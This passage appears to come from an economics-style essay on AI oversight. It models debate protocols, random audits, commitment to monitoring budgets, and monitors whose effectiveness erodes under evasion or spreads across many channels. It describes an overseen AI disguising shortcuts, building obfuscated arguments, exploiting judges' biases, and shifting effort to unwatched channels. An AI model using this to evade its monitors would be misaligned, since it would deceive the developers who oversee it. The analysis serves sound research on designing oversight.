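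Laboratory experiments reviewed by Zywicki support part of this objection. People playing inquisitorial judges tended to stop searching once they thought they knew enough, while those playing lawyers with weak cases worked harder. The adversarial system was better at uncovering facts that were private or hard to find, but otherwise did not consistently produce more information. Zywicki adds that finding extra facts is wasteful if they don't change the verdict. He concludes that defenders of the adversarial system have yet to show that its accuracy justifies its cost.

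### What rivals bring out

One reply to Tullock is that each side exposes what the other would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can conceal information but can't falsify it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the result, the parties reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Two AI reviewers with opposite rewards could work this way if both read the same log, because one of them would gain by pointing out any line that mattered.

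The result depends on the parties already having the information and being able to report it cheaply. A reviewer, for example, can't quote a command that the log never recorded. Emons and Fluet find in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* that when reporting is costly, the parties typically don't reveal everything, and the decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting.

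Another reply concerns the judge's own weaknesses. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. The jury still reaches the same decision it would with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified example shows how the biases from each side's choice of evidence can cancel out. Suppose a court has to estimate damages, and pieces of evidence are spread evenly from 10 below the true figure to 10 above it. Each side collects several pieces and shows only the most favourable one, and the court takes the midpoint. If both sides collect four, the plaintiff's best piece is 6 too high on average and the defendant's is 6 too low, so the errors cancel. If the plaintiff collects nine and the defendant still collects four, the plaintiff's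 best piece is 8 too high on average, and the court's estimate is 1 too high. If the defendant then shows nothing and the court relies on the plaintiff's piece alone, the estimate is 8 too high.

The cancelling therefore depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. In the model in *Information Gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey), when one side's evidence becomes more expensive, that side collects less and its opponent collects more. The same happened in their laboratory test, where people made mistakes about 15% of the time. In the ratio form, by contrast, two sides that started out equal would both respond by collecting less. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) finds that the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are equal, but the inquisitorial system does better once the gap in costs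 or resources is more than moderate.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued for using rival advocates because a single investigator is hard to motivate. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*. Someone has to look for reasons for and against a change, but the person in charge can base pay only on the final decision. If a single investigator finds one good reason on each side, the reasons cancel out and nothing changes, so the investigator is paid the same as for finding nothing.

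For example, suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. An investigator who earns a bonus only when the decision changes will earn it 40% of the time after searching one side and 48% of the time after searching both. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the bonus has to be 12.5 to make it worthwhile, and the investigator then earns 6 on average for work that costs 2. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, would do the same work for an average total of 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus based on the decision would persuade one investigator to do both.

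This argument is weaker for AI monitors than for people. A developer can plant shortcuts and reward a monitor for judging them correctly, whereas a court usually can't find out later who was guilty. A developer can also check how much of a log the monitor has read.

### Mixing the two systems

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the two systems as ends of a scale. A share I of the outcome depends on what the judge finds independently, and the rest depends on the parties' relative efforts, as in the ratio form with r = 1. If V is the value at stake in the parties' part of the dispute, two equal parties together spend

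(1 − I)V/2

With a stake of 100, the parties spend 20 when I = 0.6, compared with 50 in a purely adversarial system (I = 0). These figures exclude the judge's own costs. For an AI agent, I could be the weight a developer gives to records that neither side can influence, such as a network log kept outside the agent's reach.

Parisi concludes that the best system is probably a mixture, because the parties' efforts help the court even though they also cancel each other out. Relying on the judge makes more sense when the court finds evidence efficiently or when many parties compete for one award. These results assume that judges choose the effort that is best for society. If they don't, as Zywicki warns, adjusting I may not correct both the judges' effort and the parties'.

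*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2023) compares the two systems in a model and a laboratory experiment. The inquisitorial system led to less spending on litigation and tended to deter harm better, but fewer cases settled before trial.

This evidence seems to favour a single investigator when one side is much more capable than the other. But an investigator has to understand the case, and a human or a small model may be unable to follow what a much stronger model has done. AI debate is an attempt to solve this problem.

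### AI debate as a trial

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by debating themselves, and whatever reward one gains, the other loses. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell who won the argument.

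Debate is the AI oversight scheme closest to a trial. The debater arguing for the truth does the overseer's work, and the one arguing for a falsehood takes the role of the system being overseen. The judge is a person or a weaker model. The debaters compete for the training reward, so they have equal stakes. The developer pays for both debaters' computing and the judge's time.

If the reward ignores computing costs and more tokens help a debater win, each debater will use every token it is allowed. The developer therefore controls how much computing the debate uses by setting the token limit. Whether the honest debater can win within that limit is a harder question.

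Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute or, in the terms used for lawsuits, that the truth has strong merits. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find this assumption particularly worrying and add that the two debaters need to be equally able.

### When a false case is cheap to make and expensive to refute

In many forms of debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the disagreement to a single step that uses a library, and then to which version of the library is installed, so the judge only has to check the version.

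A dishonest debater can exploit this process by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to settle. The honest debater may know that one of the parts must be false but not which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Refuting a false argument can take far more work than making it. In some debates, the work of making the argument grows as a power of the problem's size, while the work of refuting it grows exponentially. If the argument took n² steps to make and 2ⁿ steps to refute, a problem of size 50 would take 2,500 steps for the first task and about a million billion for the second.

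Suppose the gap were much smaller, and refuting an argument cost only 99 times as much as making it. If r = 1, the stakes are equal and debaters pay for their own computing, the honest side would win 1% of the time and the two sides together would spend only about 2% of the prize. Low spending relative to the prize could therefore be a sign that obfuscation is working.

### What the cost theorems prove

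In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that some forms of debate protect the honest side from these costs. They consider a task made up of steps, some of which require human judgement. In one version, the first debater writes out every step, the second points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of the debaters, which makes it harder for them to give consistent false answers.

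In this version, the honest side always wins, and for a task of T steps it needs at most an amount of computing proportional to T log T, however much its opponent uses. For a task of a million steps, log T is about 20 (in base 2), so the honest side needs at most about 20 million steps multiplied by some constant. The number of human judgements does not depend on the task's length.

This limits dissipation in a way that the ratio form doesn't. The honest side's cost depends on the task, so it becomes a smaller share of the prize as the stake rises. A dishonest debater that had to pay for computing would have no reason to spend anything, because spending couldn't help it win. The developer's bill could still be too high for a long task with little at stake.

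The guarantee holds only if a person could, in principle, check the whole argument step by step, and if the debaters predict human judgements very accurately. The honest side must also write out the whole argument. For a software change, this would mean documenting every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

Human judgements also vary from person to person. The 2023 paper handles this in a second version, where the first debater states at each step how likely a human is to agree. For instance, it might say that three-quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If its opponent objects, the judge polls enough people to check that figure.

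The honest side wins this version at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgements still doesn't grow with the length of the task, provided that small changes in human answers have only a small effect on the final result, but it can be very large. If the final probability can shift by no more than the human answers do, the published protocol samples human judgement about 20 million times to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this rarely try to minimise such constants, so a practical version might need far fewer samples. People make these judgements only during training, because after that the developer accepts an answer unless the second debater objects.

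Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, avoids writing everything out. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is. The prover must then choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It can give many of the claims low probabilities, and it wins if the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

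Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can break its claim into parts that it can solve and that form a stable argument. An argument is stable if slightly different probabilities for its parts wouldn't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, would be unstable. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The debate would therefore reject some correct arguments. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

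In doubly-efficient debate, the limit on the honest side's computing depends on the length of the task, while in prover-estimator debate it depends on how much computing the opponent uses. If a dishonest prover used ten times as much, an honest estimator might need about ten times as much too. The prover-estimator theorem removes the honest side's huge disadvantage but doesn't stop both sides from using more and more computing. A developer could stop this by limiting the prover's computing.

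Chen and colleagues ask whether a second debater is needed. In their protocols, a single AI system has to prove its answer to a much weaker checker. This works if changing a small share of the human judgements behind the answer would not alter it, because the checker can then test a sample. If up to 1% of the judgements could change without affecting the answer, the most efficient protocol of this kind needs a constant multiple of 100 checks, however many judgements the task involved. The approach also works when the judgements follow a certain simple mathematical pattern. No such method works for every task, since some answers depend on every judgement being right. Where it works, the developer does not pay for a second debater but still pays for the proof.

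### Do judges reach truer verdicts?

The theorems assume a judge who can recognise a flaw once a debater points to it. Experiments have tested this assumption with mixed results. Early studies used debates of one or two turns about QuALITY, a set of reading questions on long passages, and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results from a format in which debaters could quote the text and judges could respond between turns.

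In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who heard a single expert argue for one answer did not improve significantly, which suggests that the opposing argument mattered. When several people judged and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, no voting method significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. Replacing human judges with a cheap model would therefore save money but lose the accuracy gained through debate.

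Individual human judges were wrong 42% of the time even after a debate. If the debaters were equally matched, this would put the merits of the truth at about 0.58. At r = 1, a dishonest debater could then win half the time if it were only 36% more effective than its opponent. With weighted voting, it would need to be 88% more effective. Some of the errors may come from the judges' own beliefs, which a skilled debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this by adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known answers, and concluded that such biases undermine the method.

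These experiments compare kinds of debate and judge, so their main results don't show how much extra computing helps a debater. Irving and colleagues' original experiment varied how much the judge could see. Two AI agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%, and with six, from 59.4% to 88.9%. The two extra pixels therefore added 11 percentage points without debate and less than four with debate.

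## Random checks and commitment: when the overseer moves first

In a contest, disguise makes a check more likely to fail, but some checks leave little room for disguise. An expert who works through every line of a coding agent's solution will probably find a copied fix, however well the agent hid it. The expert can't do this for every attempt, so the overseer has to choose how often to check. Economists call this an inspection game. One side chooses whether to misbehave, the other chooses whether to check, and a check reveals the truth. Extra spending on oversight funds more checks, whereas in a contest it makes a single check more likely to succeed.

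### Why heavier penalties lead to fewer checks

The solver and auditor described by Agarwal and colleagues play an inspection game. The mixed equilibrium worked out earlier for one set of payoffs follows two general formulas:

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / loss if the auditor catches it

share of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

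Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. In the earlier example, the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 4 if caught, while the auditor loses 1 for each check and gains 5 for each catch. The auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver misbehaves in 20%. If the developer doubles the solver's loss to 8, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but the solver still misbehaves in 20% of answers, so uncaught violations rise from 15% of answers to 17.5%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch instead works much better, because misbehaviour falls to 10% and the audit rate stays at 25%.

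Political scientists call this result the paradox of penalties. In laboratory studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people do inspect less when punishments are heavier, but offenders respond to punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Heavier penalties may therefore deter somewhat even where the theory predicts no effect.

Real checks are also imperfect. If a judge condemns 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, Agarwal and colleagues' extended model gives an audit rate of about 36% in the example, because each check deters less. If the auditor earned 11 for every guilty verdict, mistaken verdicts against good answers would be enough to make checking worthwhile. The auditor would then check everything and the solver would always answer honestly, but the judge would still condemn one in ten of those honest answers.

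### Training an auditor alongside a coding agent

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether adjusting rewards during training could keep both sides behaving well. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it expected a faulty program to fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose the next round's rewards from eight tables, favouring those that had recently given the best results. Three other runs kept their rewards fixed.

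| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed pass-or-fail rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

These figures come from 200 held-out tasks with eight responses each. Each method was trained only once, so another run could give a different gap. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, but the solver mostly declined tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every task, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. A version with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor also ended with a positive score on the developer's scale of values.

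Under the fixed detailed rewards, auditing collapsed partway through training, with the auditor declining to flag 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the logic of the inspection game, in which a better solver leaves the auditor less to find, but that solver was still wrong in about 60% of its held-out responses. The reward table may explain more of the collapse. The auditor gained 1 for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and lost nothing for staying silent. An auditor that often wrote bad tests would therefore do best to stay silent, however many errors there were.

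### Keeping up checks that find nothing

The overseer can instead fix its audit rate in advance and keep to it. In the example, a rate just above 25% makes good behaviour the solver's best choice every time. The overseer runs almost as many checks as in the mixed equilibrium, but misbehaviour falls from 20% to zero because the overseer keeps running checks even when they find nothing, which an auditor rewarded only for catches would stop doing.

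Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the solver's loss doubles, the overseer can halve its audit rate without causing any violations. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general version of this result for people who claim benefits or loans. In their model, the authority announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. Even so, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority. They also show that an optimal policy may not exist. For instance, at an audit rate of exactly 25%, the solver is indifferent and might misbehave, so the overseer must always audit slightly more often than that.

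### The price of deterrence

Commitment can also help in a contest, where disguise does affect the result. Suppose r = 1 and the overseer fixes its budget, x1, before the overseen system chooses x2. Under the ratio form, the overseen system's best response satisfies

a2x2 = √(a1x1 · a2V2) − a1x1

The right-hand side reaches zero when a1x1 equals a2V2. The overseer can therefore stop all spending on disguise by committing to

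x1 = (a2/a1)V2

This deterrence price is the capability ratio times the overseen system's stake. If the overseer pays only part of it, its chance of winning is the square root of the part it pays, so a quarter of the price wins half the time. The last unit before full deterrence adds V1 divided by twice the price to the overseer's expected winnings. That unit is worth buying if it adds at least 1, which requires

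a1V1 ≥ 2a2V2

Suppose the sides are equally effective, with stakes of 100 for the overseer and 10 for the agent. If both choose their spending at once, the overseer spends 8.3 and wins 91% of the time. If the overseer commits first, it spends 10 and the agent spends nothing on disguise, so under the ratio form the overseer always wins. Its expected gain after spending rises from 82.6 to 90.

The next table keeps the overseer's stake at 100 and varies its advantage, which is a1V1 divided by a2V2.

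| Overseer's advantage | Spends, both at once | Wins | Net gain | Spends, moving first | Wins | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 75% | 56.3 | 33.3 | 100% | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5% | 2.5 |

An overseer that is behind gains from committing to a smaller budget, even though it catches less. The AI responds with less disguise, and the overseer saves more than it loses from the extra missed violations. A developer whose stake reflects the full harm of a violation should accept that trade, but one that has promised a certain catch rate could not.

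The budget needed for full deterrence rises in proportion to the capability ratio. With stakes of 1,000 for the overseer and 100 for the AI, full deterrence is worth buying up to a ratio of 5, where it costs 500. Above that ratio, the overseer does better to commit less. Its best budget falls to 250 at a ratio of 10 and to 25 at a ratio of 100, where it wins only 5% of the time. The largest budget it commits, 500, is twice the most it would ever spend if both sides moved at once.

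Stopping disguise does not always stop the shortcut, because a monitor can miss even an undisguised one. In the example with stakes of 100 and 10, suppose the agent also has a small head start (b2 = 1). A committed budget of 10 still makes disguise pointless, but 9% of undisguised shortcuts pass. The agent would keep trying unless failure carried a penalty of more than a tenth of what a successful shortcut gains.

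### Who gains by moving first

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found the same pattern in a more general model. A favourite that can commit chooses more effort than it would if both sides moved at once, and an underdog that can commit chooses less. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that the earlier result, that two equal sides gain nothing from commitment, also holds for a broad class of success functions.

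A side that gains by moving first may gain even more by moving second. Pelosse (2024) notes in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that Baik and Shogren (1992) and Leininger (1993) let contestants choose the order of moves and concluded that they would move one after the other. Under the ratio form, both sides prefer the weaker side to move first. With a threefold advantage and a stake of 100, the overseer nets 66.7 by moving first and 69.4 by moving second. The agent nets nothing by moving second, but about 8% of its stake by moving first, when it commits to little disguise to avoid provoking a strong response.

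In oversight, it would be hard to arrange for the overseer to move second. It would have to know how much effort the agent had put into disguise before setting its own budget, and good disguise hides that effort. A strong overseer loses little by moving first anyway. With a tenfold advantage, it nets 90 by leading and 90.3 by following, but leading raises its chance of winning from 95% to 100%.

In the experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), people behaved roughly as this model predicts. Favourites who moved first spent more than the simultaneous equilibrium amount, and underdogs often chose their best response. Total spending was significantly higher than in the simultaneous equilibrium. Under the ratio form with equal stakes, letting the favourite move first raises total spending only if its advantage is below about 2.4. With a larger advantage, the underdog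 cuts its spending by more than the favourite increases its own.

### When deterrence costs more than it saves

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study outside attackers who look for weaknesses in an AI system. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Here, the defender commits to a rate of finding weaknesses and a speed of repairing break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker's chance of finding a weakness first follows the ratio form with r = 1.

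Faster repair lowers the attacker's stake because a break-in is worth less if it ends sooner, so the defender can deter attacks by finding weaknesses faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. When repair speed is fixed and existing defences do not already deter the attacker, Majumdar and Chavan's defender should buy full deterrence if and only if its stake is at least twice the cost of the discovery rate needed to deter the attacker. This is the same factor of two as above.

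One of their numerical examples falls just beyond this limit. A break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair speed costs 2. With no new investment, the defender expects to lose 4. Full deterrence would cost about 3.4. The best plan costs about 3.0, counting both spending and losses, and the attacker still gets in a third of the time. Cheaper repair would make break-ins shorter in this case, but not rarer.

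The same problem arises when a company buys work from an AI provider. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that could secretly use a cheaper model. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1. The user can tell good work from bad only by inspecting it, which costs the user 1. If the user inspects every time, paying for the work and the inspection uses up the whole value.

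Selective inspection can reduce the cost. Saig and colleagues used data on language models answering general questions, with response length as a free first signal. Under the best contract, the user inspected only short answers and paid 47 cents for those that people preferred to a reference answer. This left the user with an expected $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that did not adapt to the first signal.

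### Promises that are tempting to break

Saig and colleagues show that a contract with random inspection has no optimum, because the user can always gain by inspecting less often and promising more. Inspecting one job in ten and paying 10 for each good result found would leave the provider's expected pay at 1 and cut the average inspection cost to 0.1. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 would be cheaper still, so random inspection seems to solve the provider problem at almost no cost.

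The user would also want to break this promise. Once the provider has delivered the work, an inspection costs the user 1 and may oblige the user to pay 100, so the user would rather not inspect. If the user can't commit to an inspection rate, Saig and colleagues require the user to be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Otherwise, the provider would have no reason to believe that the user inspects at random. Under this restriction, random inspection still beats a fixed rule in some cases, but not all.

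An overseer that deters all violations is similarly tempted to cut its budget. In the contest with stakes of 100 and 10, it could save nearly all of its 10 this way once the agent has given up on disguise. A developer can make such cuts harder by paying for computing in advance, writing the audit rate into software that the monitoring team can't change, or giving the job to an outside auditor. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic research in which a separately rewarded supervisor restores commitment but might collude with the party it watches.

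Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but have not yet tested, a protocol that combines an auditor with random review. A judge examines every answer the auditor flags and a fixed share of the rest, chosen at random after the solver and auditor have finished. In the earlier example, the solver behaves if a bad answer has more than a 25% chance of review. If the judge makes no mistakes and reviews 10% of unflagged answers, the auditor needs to flag only slightly more than a sixth of bad ones. An auditor that stops working also risks a penalty whenever random review finds a bad answer it missed.

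Random checks and commitment are unnecessary when the overseer and the agent share a goal. *The Oversight Game* gives the agent and the human a shared reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the two learned to avoid all unsafe moves while intervening 28% of the time. The human could not override the agent when it acted alone, so safety depended entirely on the agent asking.

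The paper's guarantee weakens quickly if the agent also has private interests. Suppose these shift rewards by at most 0.1 per step, and the players discount the future by 1% per step. A change that benefits the agent could then lower the human's payoff by up to 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe move. This is a worst-case bound, and typical losses could be much smaller.

### Whether the overseen system notices

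A commitment can deter an AI system only if the system responds to it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI audits with security games, in which a defender commits to a random pattern of protection and an attacker sees the pattern before choosing a target. American agencies have used these models to schedule air marshals and coast guard patrols. Kim and colleagues concede that attackers rarely see a full audit plan, but they defend the assumption as cautious because a plan that works when partly leaked should also work when secret.

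This reasoning works when the attacker uses the information to find an unguarded target. It is less reassuring when the plan is meant to deter any attack, because an agent that never learns about the checks has no reason to give up. In that case, assuming that the agent sees them is optimistic.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2007) shows that, in theory, even a small cost of observing the first mover's budget can undo a commitment. Pelosse explains that a second mover who already expects a particular budget won't pay to confirm it. In the example, the overseer could then cut its budget from 10 to 8.3 unseen, and the agent would expect that too, so the result is the same as if both sides had moved at once.

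Pelosse shows that commitment keeps its value if the first mover randomises its budget and the second mover can buy a rough signal of that budget instead of an exact one. The signal is worth having because the budget is unpredictable. This result applies when the first mover is the favourite. It suggests that an overseer in that position could vary its monitoring budget from task to task and let the agent see some evidence of the budget.

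A fixed audit rate affects a policy in training through the rewards it loses, even if the policy has no beliefs about the rate. If the developer checks 10% of attempts, a thousand attempts include about 100 checks, which is enough to affect training. If the developer instead checks one attempt in 10,000 and makes the penalty a thousand times larger, the expected loss is the same, but there is a 90% chance that a thousand attempts include no checks. Training would then strengthen the shortcut. Rare checks with huge penalties are therefore a poor way to train a policy, even though they require less auditing.

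A system that pursues its own goals is a harder case, since it may doubt what the developer tells it, expect fewer checks after deployment, or shift its evasion to an unmonitored channel. The developer can offer evidence, such as a record of past checks, but can't be sure the system will find it convincing. But an overseer that is far ahead loses little if its commitment fails. In the example with stakes of 100 and 10, suppose the overseer commits to 10 and the agent ignores this and spends 0.8 on disguise, as it would if both moved at once. The overseer still wins 92% of the time and nets 82.4, compared with 82.6 if it had never tried to commit.

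## When evasion weakens the monitor, and when there are several channels to watch

In the standard contest, a unit of monitoring achieves the same amount whatever the other side does, which may overstate the overseer's effectiveness. A monitor built to catch past shortcuts becomes less useful once the agent has adapted to it, and the agent may also shift its effort to areas the monitor doesn't cover. Two models from cybersecurity address these cases, with a defender as the overseer and an attacker as the overseen system.

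### A monitor that loses effectiveness

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, starts from the ratio form and lets the attacker's spending reduce the defender's effectiveness. A violation succeeds with probability

q = q0·h(x2) / (q0·h(x2) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(x2)·s·x1))

Here q0 is the success rate before either side spends anything. For a coding agent, it could be the share of shortcuts that pass the ordinary tests when there is no monitor. The function h starts at 1 and rises with x2, because some effort helps a violation succeed whether or not anyone is monitoring, which Bono calls amplification. The function δ is the effect of each unit of monitoring, and it falls as x2 rises, which Bono calls erosion. The constant s measures how much information the monitor has.

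Suppose q0 is 50%, s is 1, h is √(1 + x2) and δ is 1/(1 + x2). Against three units of monitoring, a violation with no evasion effort succeeds 20% of the time, and three units of evasion raise this to 53%. Amplification alone would raise it to 33%, so erosion accounts for more than half of the increase.

### Why more monitoring can invite more evasion

Erosion helps the overseen system only if there is monitoring to erode. In the example, the first bit of evasion raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points per unit when there is no monitoring and by 22 points when monitoring, x1, is 1. The gain doesn't fall back to 12.5 points until x1 reaches 8, whereas without erosion it would fall from the start. In Katz's lawsuits, only a favourite responds to an opponent's extra spending by spending more. With erosion, an underdog may do so too, since the overseen system is already the underdog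 at x1 = 1, where an undisguised violation succeeds only a third of the time.

Bono compares the two sides' marginal returns in a single ratio, R, which is the rise in q from a little more x2 divided by the fall in q from a little more x1:

R = h′(1 + δ·s·x1)/(h·δ·s) + |δ′|·x1/δ

Here h′ and δ′ are the slopes of h and δ. The first term comes from amplification and the second from erosion. The erosion term is zero without monitoring and grows in proportion to x1. In the example, R starts at 0.5, so the first unit of monitoring does twice as much as the first unit of evasion. After three units of unopposed monitoring, R is 5. Most of that increase comes from ordinary diminishing returns, as the return to monitoring falls from 25 points to 4 while the return to evasion rises only from 12.5 points to 20.

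In equilibrium, each side's last unit earns exactly what it costs, so R equals V1/V2 if both sides are spending and pay the same price per unit. An overseer with ten times the other side's stake would have an R of 10 however good its monitor was, so a high R isn't a sign that the overseer is losing. Bono describes the equilibrium under steep erosion as one with a high R. Erosion changes how much each side spends there and how often violations succeed, but it can't change R.

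### Stable and still expensive

The next table shows the equilibrium in the same example with stakes of 100 on each side. Effectiveness is now 1/(1 + βx2), so with a higher β it falls faster as x2 rises.

| Erosion (β) | Overseer spends | Overseen system spends | Total | Violations that succeed | Overseer's losses plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 18 | 16% | 29 |
| 0.1 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 48 | 44% | 65 |
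| 1 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 18 | 74% | 79 |

When evasion weakens the monitor mildly, the two sides become evenly matched and spend heavily. When evasion weakens it severely, total spending returns to its level with an unweakened monitor, but more than four times as many violations succeed because monitoring is no longer worth much to the overseer.

Bono's first proposition is that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides spend. It requires amplification to have diminishing returns, and it is then enough that effectiveness falls no faster than 1/(1 + βx2). Under that condition, if the first unit of evasion halves a monitor's effectiveness, at least a third of the original effectiveness remains after the second unit and at least a quarter after the third. A monitor that lost half its remaining effectiveness with every unit would break this condition, and Bono notes that the model can then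 have several equilibria.

The printed proof doesn't establish the proposition as stated, because it puts the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff before maximising. That describes an attacker that moves first and anticipates the reply, but in the proposition both sides choose at once and each takes the other's spending as given. Each of the three cases in the table does have exactly one pure equilibrium.

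The second proposition is that spending reaches equilibrium from any starting point if each side keeps moving its spending smoothly towards its current best response. This requires that there is only one equilibrium and that best responses stay within bounds. Spending can't cycle forever, because a cycle would have to enclose an area of possible spending pairs that stayed the same size, and this kind of adjustment steadily shrinks any such area. The first proposition doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium, though, because it doesn't rule out others in which one side spends nothing. Large jumps can also overshoot. In Bono's simulations, each side closed 15% of the gap to its best response at every step, and spending converged.

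An overseer that starts late ends up at the same equilibrium as one that starts early, but more violations succeed along the way.

### Many channels and shared signals

A monitor for a coding agent might have to follow commands, network requests, files and messages. Bono assumes N equal channels and, in the harshest case, a fixed capacity for interpreting signals that the defender splits evenly among them. A clue from one channel may help on another, and γ measures how much, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Before either side has spent anything,

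R = αN / (δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1)))

where α is the initial slope of h and δ0 is the monitor's initial effectiveness. In the running example, R is 0.5 with one channel.

| Channels | No sharing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the monitoring on each channel becomes negligible as the number of channels grows. Full sharing makes the ratio independent of the number of channels, which is Bono's central result. The formula also implies that with partial sharing, R can never exceed 0.5/γ in this example.

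Bono concludes that full sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from extra channels, but this is true only of the ratio. If a violation on each channel has an independent 5% chance of success and the overseen system tries them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten channels and 99% with a hundred. The harsh case also assumes that capacity doesn't grow with the number of channels, which fits a team of human analysts better than an automated monitor whose computing budget can expand.

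These scaling results follow from the formula by algebra, given equal channels and sharing that costs nothing. Other claims in the paper have weaker support, including the claim that enough sharing makes attackers give up complex attacks across several channels. The proof assumes that the net gain from such attacks falls steadily as sharing increases and eventually turns negative, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The paper also claims that organisations spend too much on their own defences and too little on pooling signals. Bono acknowledges that this is an economic argument without a formal derivation. Microsoft's *James Bono* profile page lists the economist as an applied researcher at the company, which sells the kind of security platform that would pool these signals.

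### When detection moves effort elsewhere

Bono's overseen system spends one budget that affects every channel. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, instead let an attacker divide one unit of effort between a channel that the defender can watch and one that it can't. The gain from each channel is its strength, g, times effort raised to a power k below 1, so returns diminish. The attacker does best to put this share of its effort into the unwatched channel:

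share = 1 / (1 + (g_watched/g_unwatched)^(1/(1 − k)))

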